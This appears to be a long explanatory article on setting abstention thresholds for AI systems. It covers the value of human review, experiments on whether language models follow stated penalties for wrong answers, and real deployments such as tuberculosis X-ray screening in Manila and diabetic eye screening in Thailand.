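Human review helps less with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right, and some of its apparent errors were faults in the answer key. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, the best policy would still send them 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but accuracy would be less than half a percentage point higher than with full automation. The policy would avoid about three errors for every 100 statements sent to people, so a human decision is worth paying for only if it costs less than about 3% of the cost of an error. The results might differ for professional fact-checkers or for politically charged claims.

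### What to tell people when the system defers

A human reviewer's accuracy can depend on what the system tells them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* tested this by asking 198 people recruited online to judge whether each of 80 wildlife photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its guess was right for half. The experiment varied whether participants learned that the model had deferred and whether they saw its guess.

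Participants who saw neither message were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those told only that the model had deferred. The researchers think this message led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

Showing people the model's guess lowered their accuracy overall. Without the deferral message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People and the model tended to find the same pictures hard. Most people would have agreed with the model's correct guesses anyway, so seeing them helped little. On the pictures the model got wrong, people were close to chance and easier to mislead.

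Under the earlier assumptions (no reviewer, a loss of 100 for an error and 5 for the fallback's time), the deferral message raises the threshold from 0.53 to 0.57, a useful gain for one line of text. The researchers doubt that the exact pattern will carry over to other tasks, and two wildlife experts who tried the survey responded somewhat differently, though the deferral message helped both. Still, the X-ray and fact-checking experiments also found little or no benefit in showing people an uncertain prediction. A system that defers should probably say so and withhold its prediction, at least until the person has made a first judgment.

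### Why agreement can be a bad sign

Operators often don't know what share of errors reviewers catch, only how often reviewers agree with the system. In *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, Nowak, Opalek and colleagues (2026) simulated how this can go wrong in screening for systematic reviews, where researchers sort through large numbers of titles and abstracts to find every relevant study. A classifier with two thresholds recommended including a record, excluding it or postponing the decision, and a simulated human screened alongside it.

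The experiment used 160 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, with 60 for tuning the method and the other 100 for testing it. Under realistic human errors, recall (the share of relevant studies kept) was at least 95%, and only 2–3% of records remained postponed for manual review.

Nowak and colleagues then deliberately introduced two faults into the system. First, they trained the classifier on random labels. It postponed 12.6% of records, and recall stayed at 97.5%. Abstention worked as intended because the useless classifier passed more decisions to people. Second, they made the human's errors closely match the classifier's. Recall fell below 90%, but the rates of disagreement and postponement stayed low, so neither rate revealed the problem.

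How often a reviewer agrees with a system doesn't show how many errors the reviewer catches. If the system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the errors and changes no correct answers agrees 99% of the time, and one who approves everything agrees 100% of the time. Rising agreement can therefore mean that the system has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Approval rates in coding tools are ambiguous in the same way. The operator can find out which explanation is right by planting errors, or by having someone judge a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers.

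### Turning the catch rates into thresholds

The table applies the threshold formula to four of the measured rates, with the same invented losses as before: 100 for an uncaught error, 10 for a caught one and 8 for an abstention that a fallback takes over. U is the loss from leaving a case unanswered, and the last column gives the value of U below which losing both humans should raise the threshold. The figures don't account for right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

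| Task and reviewers | Catch rate | Threshold with this reviewer | Break-even U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram categories, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 0.90 | 10 |
| Mammogram categories, very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 0.86 | 14 |
| False aneurysm marks, very experienced readers | 63.3% | 0.81 | 19 |
| Management of cancers, advanced residents | 96% | 0.41 | 59 |

The abstention threshold is 0.92 with no reviewer. It can be lowered by only about 0.02 if an inexperienced radiologist checks the mammogram suggestions, but the system can answer nearly everything if the reviewer is an advanced resident who catches 96% of errors. The same written review policy can therefore support either threshold, depending on who does the reviewing.

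Laboratory experiments may underestimate how many errors reviewers catch in some workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and a real system's mistakes may be easier to spot. Reviewers at work can also learn where a tool tends to fail, and they may be able to consult a colleague or the patient's earlier films. Some are more suspicious of the software than the experiment encouraged participants to be. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software.

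Other differences make laboratory rates too high. Participants know that researchers are studying them, and they rarely face a full day's queue. These differences may not matter much. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment were about as accurate as those who originally read the same films in hospital, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results. This suggests that they tried about as hard as usual, but it does not show how many of a system's rare errors they would catch.

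For an accurate system, the most important difference between the laboratory and real work is probably that errors are rarer at work. In the earlier calculation, lowering the error rate from 50% to 10% cut the catch rate from 84% to 46%, even though reviewers' skill and effort stayed the same. Overestimating the catch rate by this much matters most when the laboratory catch rate is high. If the true catch rate at work is half the measured one, the threshold rises only from 0.86 to 0.90 for the very experienced mammogram readers, but from 0.41 to 0.86 for the advanced residents.

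## Experiments on whether language models adjust their own thresholds

In the worked example, the threshold should rise from 0.58 to 0.92 when the reviewer leaves and a fallback remains. An operator of X-ray software can make that change by editing a number, but a language model produces "I don't know" in the same way as any other text, so there may be no number to edit. The obvious alternative is to state in the prompt how bad each outcome is, and several research groups have tested whether models then abstain accordingly. If they don't, there is little reason to expect them to adjust sensibly when told that the reviewer has left.

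### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, a model never scores higher by abstaining than by guessing. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

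Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. A model that is right with probability p can expect a score from answering of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. The prompt can also state the rule as rewards of 1 for a right answer, t (the threshold) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Both versions are Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining. In the worked example, losing the reviewer would raise the stated penalty from about 1.4 to 11.5.

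Kalai and colleagues tried the reward version on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. With one exception, abstention rose with each increase in the threshold. Stating the rule also improved the scores. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question when the prompt gave the rule and 0.05 when it didn't.

At higher thresholds the models still answered far too often. All four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Gemini 3 Pro averaged −1.50 at 0.9, where each error cancelled nine right answers, so it must have answered at least a sixth of the questions wrongly.

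Prompts seem better at switching abstention off than at setting a chosen threshold between the two extremes. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions under an ordinary prompt and only 1.5% when the prompt told it always to guess. The share it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. An operator who can no longer fall back on human review and needs an answer to every question can probably get one by adding a sentence to the prompt.

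Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong at that penalty averages −9.1 points per question.

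The type of question may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts, which a model may recognise as unfamiliar, while working through a mathematics problem usually produces some answer. Both studies also used older models, and today's leading models might respond better.

### A high abstention rate without a threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked whether a model that abstains a lot is actually following the stated threshold. The main test used 12 versions of small open models, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Each version answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half of the conditions, the prompt also had a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates on 500 questions were:

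| Prompt | No stated threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it. Someone who tested only one threshold and saw 91% abstention could easily conclude that the models were following the threshold.

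Other changes of wording affected the abstention rate more than changing the number did. Two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A version with point penalties, adapted from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, produced 24% (Moon corrected the preprint's penalty from 2 to 3). A line that allowed "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55%.

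Some decisions were also inconsistent with each other. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it should not answer the same question at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, the final version of OLMo 3 broke this rule on 40% of questions, and the average across the 12 versions was 13.5%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, which would make some of these reversals reasonable.

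Abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for a rise, but it didn't rise without the line either. In four other models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon then showed a model its own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate that probability itself. The prompt asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

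Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on real questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the "I abstain" line. Apparently, a model can compare two numbers in a prompt without applying the comparison to its own answers.

Moon tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study did respond to the threshold. The −0.8-point figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial model. An operator of such a model probably still has to test several thresholds before trusting any of them.

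### Confidence affects which questions a model declines

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations they tested, such as how easy it was to find relevant facts.

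The researchers also directly changed the confidence of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference in its internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

In a final experiment, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if their confidence was below a threshold stated in the prompt. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but their actual cut-off did not match the stated one. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. The most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a calibrated model would have answered every question.

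Confidence therefore helps determine which questions a model declines, but the prompt has a weaker effect on how many it declines. This fits Moon's results reasonably well, although Kumaran and colleagues used larger models and stated the steps explicitly.

### Default thresholds differ between models

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds that models use when nobody gives them one. Eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The prompt included a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. *Act or Escalate?* defines a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

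If the human is always available and always right, the best threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of a human decision. The last column shows the value of R for which each implicit threshold would be best.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Value of R that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
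| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Neither size nor developer predicted the threshold. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which are from the same family, were 38 points apart. A company that switched between them to save money could drastically change its escalation policy without meaning to.

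Defaults can differ just as much on factual questions, even between models that are about equally accurate when told to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told two OpenAI models always to guess on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini only 2.6%.

Miscalibration also changes the effective threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that a model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will apply a threshold of 0.92 as if it were 0.82. In their tests, models were overconfident in 66% of combinations of model and condition.

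### When the model works through the costs

Stating the penalties worked better when the model could reason before deciding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for answering. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
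|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

This is more encouraging than Moon's results, but the task was easier because the prompt supplied an estimate of accuracy. In Moon's one comparable test without that estimate, a reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

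DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. The examples showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, for cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on a dataset it had not seen in training.

Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the share of right choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Training can evidently teach a model to weigh costs, but giving it a reliable estimate of its own accuracy is harder.

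### Telling the model whether anyone will check

These experiments changed the stated penalty, the threshold, the accuracy figure or the wording. None varied only whether a human would check the answer, and a model that responds to the other changes might still not respond to a sentence about the reviewer.

A direct test would ask a model the same questions under prompts that differ in only one sentence. One prompt would say that a reviewer reads every answer and catches 90% of the errors, and another would say that nobody will check. The test would also need a control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, since Moon's results show that incidental wording can shift abstention by tens of points.

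A model that becomes more cautious whenever no human reviewer is available would pass a test that varies only the reviewer's availability, but it would still withhold help from the walker whose companion has chest pain. The experiment therefore has to vary the fallback and the harm of not answering separately from whether a reviewer is available.

### Training a threshold into the model

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training instead of the prompt. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a score for each attempt. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for an error.

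On logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained without a penalty for wrong answers got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%.

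Training with a penalty gave much better control than prompting, but each penalty produced a separate model. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors were not penalised and −2.36 when the penalty for each error was 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 when the penalty was 20. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt. Its behaviour shifted in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did not match the models trained for a specific penalty.

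They suggest using the versions in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing each unanswered question to a less cautious one. This reached 88.1% accuracy on the puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts per question. But the last version almost always answers. This would be dangerous for questions about mushrooms, though it suits a service that has no fallback and where not answering does serious harm.

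Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had little success in training Qwen3-14B to follow requested thresholds. They trained it at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in a control version whose training score ignored the requested threshold.

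One possible reason is that the training method rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions where some attempts answer and others abstain.

Moon got better results by training OLMo 3 on more thresholds. A version trained at only 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, so it did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But an operator could unintentionally undo the safety training in both versions by asking for brevity. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made them answer about 93% of questions at a threshold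 of 0.75.

### Keeping the threshold outside the model

The remaining option is to have the model answer every question and let a separate program decide whether to release each answer. Moon did this by asking each model, in a new conversation, whether its proposed answer was true or false, and reading the probability it assigned to "true". Moon then used questions with known answers to adjust these probabilities to match how often the model was right. The program released an answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold.

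Across the 12 versions, the program released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Coverage can't rise with the threshold under this arrangement, whatever the model does. With the "I abstain" line, the same models answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The program clearly scored better at 0.5, but the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number would be simpler, but often wouldn't work, because a threshold can't separate good answers from bad ones if nearly all of them have the same score. OLMo 3's final version stated at least 90% confidence for 93% of its answers, though none of the 12 versions was right more than 61% of the time.

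Terven and colleagues improved the score by training a second copy of their model to judge answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this selector released 30.9% of answers on average, compared with 20.2% for a filter like Moon's, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%, a far larger change than training the answering model produced. At 0.85, the simpler filter released only two of 2,000 answers.

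A filter depends on calibration questions that resemble the real ones. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the program answered too often at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. Terven and colleagues' selector had the same problem on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. At a threshold of 0.85, 34% of the answers it released were wrong, when no more than 15% should have been.

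Kalai and colleagues tested a method that needs no calibration questions. The model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The method is a useful filter, but the agreement check gives only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to raise when human review ends for the day.

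### Which threshold can change when reviewers go home

| Where the threshold is | How to change it when reviewers leave | Main weakness in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Rewrite a sentence | Wording can matter more than the stated number |
| In training | Switch to a version trained with another penalty | Each penalty needs its own version |
| Outside the model | Change a number in a program | Calibration fails on unfamiliar questions |

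The external threshold is the best choice for a service whose staffing changes hourly, because the program can change settings with the staff rota and the operator can test each setting in advance. Specialised versions of the model are a reasonable alternative if there are only a few staffing patterns, such as day and night. A prompt alone is hard to justify unless the operator has checked that it produces the intended threshold on that model.

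A program that only filters a model's answers can withhold them but can't supply one that the model declined to give. This matters when human review becomes unavailable and the threshold for answering should fall. The operator should therefore tell the model always to give its best guess, which prompts are good at eliciting, and let the program decide whether to release it. For an agent that takes many actions, the program would need a confidence estimate before each consequential action, and results on short factual questions are a poor guide to how good those estimates would be.

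The operator also has to collect the calibration questions while people are still available to supply the right answers. The set can be small. In Moon's tests on OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a filter calibrated on 100 labelled questions did worse than always abstaining, but one calibrated on 200 did slightly better, and using all 2,540 helped only a little more.

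## Deployments where specialists are scarce or absent

Some health services have never had enough specialists to review a system's answers or take over the cases it declines. In 2022, Adamawa State in Nigeria had two certified radiologists in the public sector for about 4.5 million people (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023, *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software for interpreting chest X-ray*). If software declined a chest X-ray there, probably nobody would read it. Creswell and colleagues also note that software breakdowns can badly disrupt screening, particularly at sites with no human reader.

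### Tuberculosis screening in Tondo

Tondo is the largest district of Manila, and a third of its 654,000 residents live in extreme poverty. In 2022, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began sending a truck with an X-ray machine into its neighbourhoods about three times a week. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team then introduced CAD4TB, a program that scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. People gave a sputum sample for Xpert, a rapid molecular test, if their score was above a cut-off or if they had symptoms such as a cough lasting two weeks.

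This cut-off governs referral rather than abstention, because the software scores every film and never declines one. A low score is in effect an answer that no test is needed, and a high score sends the person to a laboratory test rather than to a human expert.

The laboratory corrects nearly every false alarm before anyone starts treatment, but a missed case is checked only if the person has symptoms or someone overrules the score. One staff member felt lucky to have a radiologist who could overrule it.

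To choose the first cut-off, the team looked back at 641 people screened before the software arrived. The radiologists had referred 224 of them, or 35%. The team ran the same films through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so using that as the cut-off would have meant referring the same number of people, though not necessarily the same ones. The team set the cut-off slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases at first.

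The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people referred by score, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. At a cut-off of 25 it referred 37.5%, or about 33 people on a full day. After two weeks the team raised the cut-off to 28, and in July 2023 to 32.

| Cut-off | People screened | Referred by score | Positive tests among those referred | Cases found per 100 screened |
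|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 of 32 | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 of 2,585 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 of 1,377 | 4.2 |

The first row rests on only two cases, so its low yield means little.

The laboratory's limit forced the team to raise the threshold to 28. Referrals were then within the limit, but the team raised the threshold again, to 32, because few of the lowest-scoring people had tuberculosis. Only 1.5% of samples from people scoring 28 to 31 were positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35. No longer testing the lower group while still testing the higher one implies that a missed case is as bad as somewhere between 30 and 70 unnecessary tests.

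Carnimeo and colleagues estimate that the change saved 402 tests and would have missed seven of 340 known cases. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 25.9%. That is about 18 tests saved per missed case, and the team considered it unacceptable. (The paper also gives the loss as 15.5%, but that figure covers only the step from 50 to 60.)

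The yield fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, but losing seven cases in 340 would explain only about 0.1 points of that drop. The rest could be chance, or different people may have come to the truck. The estimate of missed cases is also incomplete, because most people who scored below 28 never gave a sample. The queue models have the same selective feedback problem, with an expert instead of a laboratory.

A higher cut-off can increase the number of cases found if it allows the service to screen more people. At a cut-off of 32, a full day of 87 people produces about 21 referrals, so nine laboratory places go unused. If the truck could screen 121 people a day, it would fill all 30 places and find about five cases, compared with about four at a cut-off of 28. If the truck cannot screen more than 87 people a day, the higher cut-off only reduces the number of laboratory tests.

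The team also raised the limit itself by buying two more Xpert machines and hiring two technicians. Slow results were a particular problem in Tondo because many people move around for work at the port and might leave before their results came back. A referral whose result comes too late is much like a case where the model abstains and nobody takes over.

Staff accepted some missed cases because they expected symptoms to persist and the person to be diagnosed later. This seems optimistic because 26% of the tuberculosis cases found in a 2016 national survey had no symptoms, and people who move often may not return to the same clinic.

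### Why one programme's cut-off fails in another

The Manila team could not have copied a cut-off from a published study. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, tested 12 products on chest X-rays from 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. One product, CAD4TB, needed a cut-off of 3 to detect 90% of the cases. An earlier study of the same version had given a cut-off of 50, which would have detected only 64% of the South African cases.

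Among the other products, one needed a cut-off of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 to detect 80% of the cases, and another needed 0.05. These scores rank films by how suspicious they look, but they are not calibrated probabilities.

Qin and colleagues also modelled a population of 9,000 people, 2% of whom have the disease. With their accuracy figures for CAD4TB, the effect of each cut-off would be roughly as follows:

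| CAD4TB cut-off | Cases detected, out of 180 | Share of people referred for a test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162 | 45% |
| 12 | 146 | 30% |

A laboratory with Tondo's 35% limit could not support the cut-off of 3. It would need either more testing capacity or a cut-off closer to 12, which would miss about 16 more people. If it could test only 10% of people, even the best product would detect 75% of the cases. These figures are probably too favourable, because the sample left out people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal film.

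A single cut-off can also be wrong for part of a population. Tuberculosis often leaves scars on the lungs, which make later X-rays harder to interpret. To detect 90% of cases, the product qXR needed a cut-off of 0.14 for people who had never had the disease and 0.34 for people who had. Even with separate cut-offs, it would refer two-thirds of healthy people with a history of tuberculosis, compared with one-third of those without.

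Local calibration doesn't always require a large study. Creswell and colleagues describe programmes that had a radiologist and the software read the same films for a short time, and tested everyone flagged by either. If the people flagged only by the radiologist do not have tuberculosis, the cut-off is at least as sensitive as the radiologist. A few weeks of a visiting radiologist's time may therefore be better spent on calibration than on signing reports. In many places, though, even a short period of parallel reading is impossible.

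Programmes can readjust the cut-off as conditions change. Creswell and colleagues report that users valued being able to raise it where tests were scarce and lower it elsewhere in the same campaign. Some human readers had found it hard to change their habits in this way.

### When the WHO allows software to replace a reader

The World Health Organization (WHO) allows software to replace the human reader of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for TB (*Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease*, 2021). The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline, and in June 2025 announced that six products met its standard (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

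In the screening studies the WHO reviewed, the software detected 90% to 92% of cases and correctly cleared 23% to 66% of people without the disease. Human readers detected 82% to 93% and cleared 14% to 63%. The WHO's experts thought these figures might understate the software's advantage, because in many places the alternative is a general practitioner with no training in radiology.

In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) uses "replace" to refer only to the radiologist's decision. Trained radiographers still take the films and check their quality. The specification excludes products that only assist a human reader, so a manufacturer cannot meet it by assuming that a radiologist will catch the errors.

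The software is also not supposed to make a diagnosis. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, say it should be used with confirmatory testing and clinical oversight. They think the programme should choose the cut-off based on local priorities, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the number of tests available.

This arrangement may do little for someone with an illness other than tuberculosis. The WHO's 2021 guideline lists the software's inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback. A radiologist checking a film for tuberculosis might notice a tumour, but a program that detects only tuberculosis could give the same film a low score, and no one would then review it.

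### Refused photographs in Thai eye clinics

An earlier deployment in Thailand involved abstention. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied 11 clinics that used a Google system to look for eye damage caused by diabetes (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system graded the photographs or rejected them as too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, and nurses felt able to read some of the rejected photographs themselves.

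Under the original protocol, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see an ophthalmologist elsewhere, even if nothing suggested disease. This could mean a long journey and lost pay. Nurses at some clinics discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause unnecessary hardship.

The researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists looked at the rejected photographs and the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. This made deferral less burdensome for patients without changing the system's standard for a gradable image.

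An example with invented numbers shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and nobody reviews the system's answers. If a journey to the hospital costs 15, the ophthalmologist is wrong on 3% of cases, 60% of patients make the journey, and the others each lose 20, then the expected cost of abstaining is 18.8 and the best threshold is 0.81. If an equally accurate specialist instead reviews every rejected photograph remotely at a cost of 5, the best threshold rises to 0.92, as in the earlier worked example, so a system that was too strict for the first arrangement can be sensible under the second.

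Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) reported a larger trial of the system in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who read the images. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% needed a referral for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Even an accurate system can refer more patients than a small specialist service can see.

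### Learning when a radiologist would help

The Thai system rejected photographs because of their quality, regardless of whether a specialist could do better with them. CoDoC, a method from Google and DeepMind, directly compares the AI's performance with that of clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic system without retraining it. The method needs only the system's scores, clinicians' decisions and the true results for a set of past cases.

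CoDoC uses a weight λ, between 0 and 1, for how much it matters to detect disease rather than to clear healthy people. For each score z, the gain from deferring can be written as:

λ × f₁(z) × (h₁ − m₁) + (1 − λ) × f₀(z) × (h₀ − m₀)

Here f₁(z) and f₀(z) measure how common the score is among people with and without the disease. The clinician's chances of being right about these two groups at that score are h₁ and h₀. The system's are m₁ and m₀, which are each 0 or 1 because the system always gives the same answer at a given score. CoDoC defers when the total is positive.

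If the system would report disease at some score, m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0. Deferring can then only reduce the number of true cases caught and the number of healthy people wrongly flagged, and λ determines whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Few past cases have any particular score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when fewer than about 1,000 past cases were available, but made almost no difference with large datasets.

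Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past tuberculosis screenings of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using five commercial products. It improved three of them, sparing 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 of every 100 people without tuberculosis an unnecessary laboratory test, without a significant loss of detected cases.

These gains required a lot of radiologists' time. For the first product, a radiologist had to read about 34 of every 100 films to spare fewer than three people a test. For the product that gained most, a radiologist had to read 26 to spare at most five people a test. Even with that product, the readings would save money only if each cost less than about a fifth of the price of a test. A service with two radiologists for several million people should probably buy the tests.

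CoDoC did not improve the two strongest products. To test whether a better deferral rule might have helped, the researchers let the method choose up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and trained it on the same cases used to test it. Even with this advantage, deferral improved the results very little. One of the two products detected 92.8% of cases and cleared 69.1% of people without the disease, compared with 89.4% and 62.4% for the radiologists. The scores did not identify a group of films on which the radiologists outperformed the products by enough to make deferral worthwhile.

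This result is useful to an understaffed service because it identifies products for which deferring doubtful films to a radiologist would achieve very little. However, it applies only to those radiologists, that population, and rules based on the score. A rule that also used a patient's age or medical history might still identify cases worth deferring.

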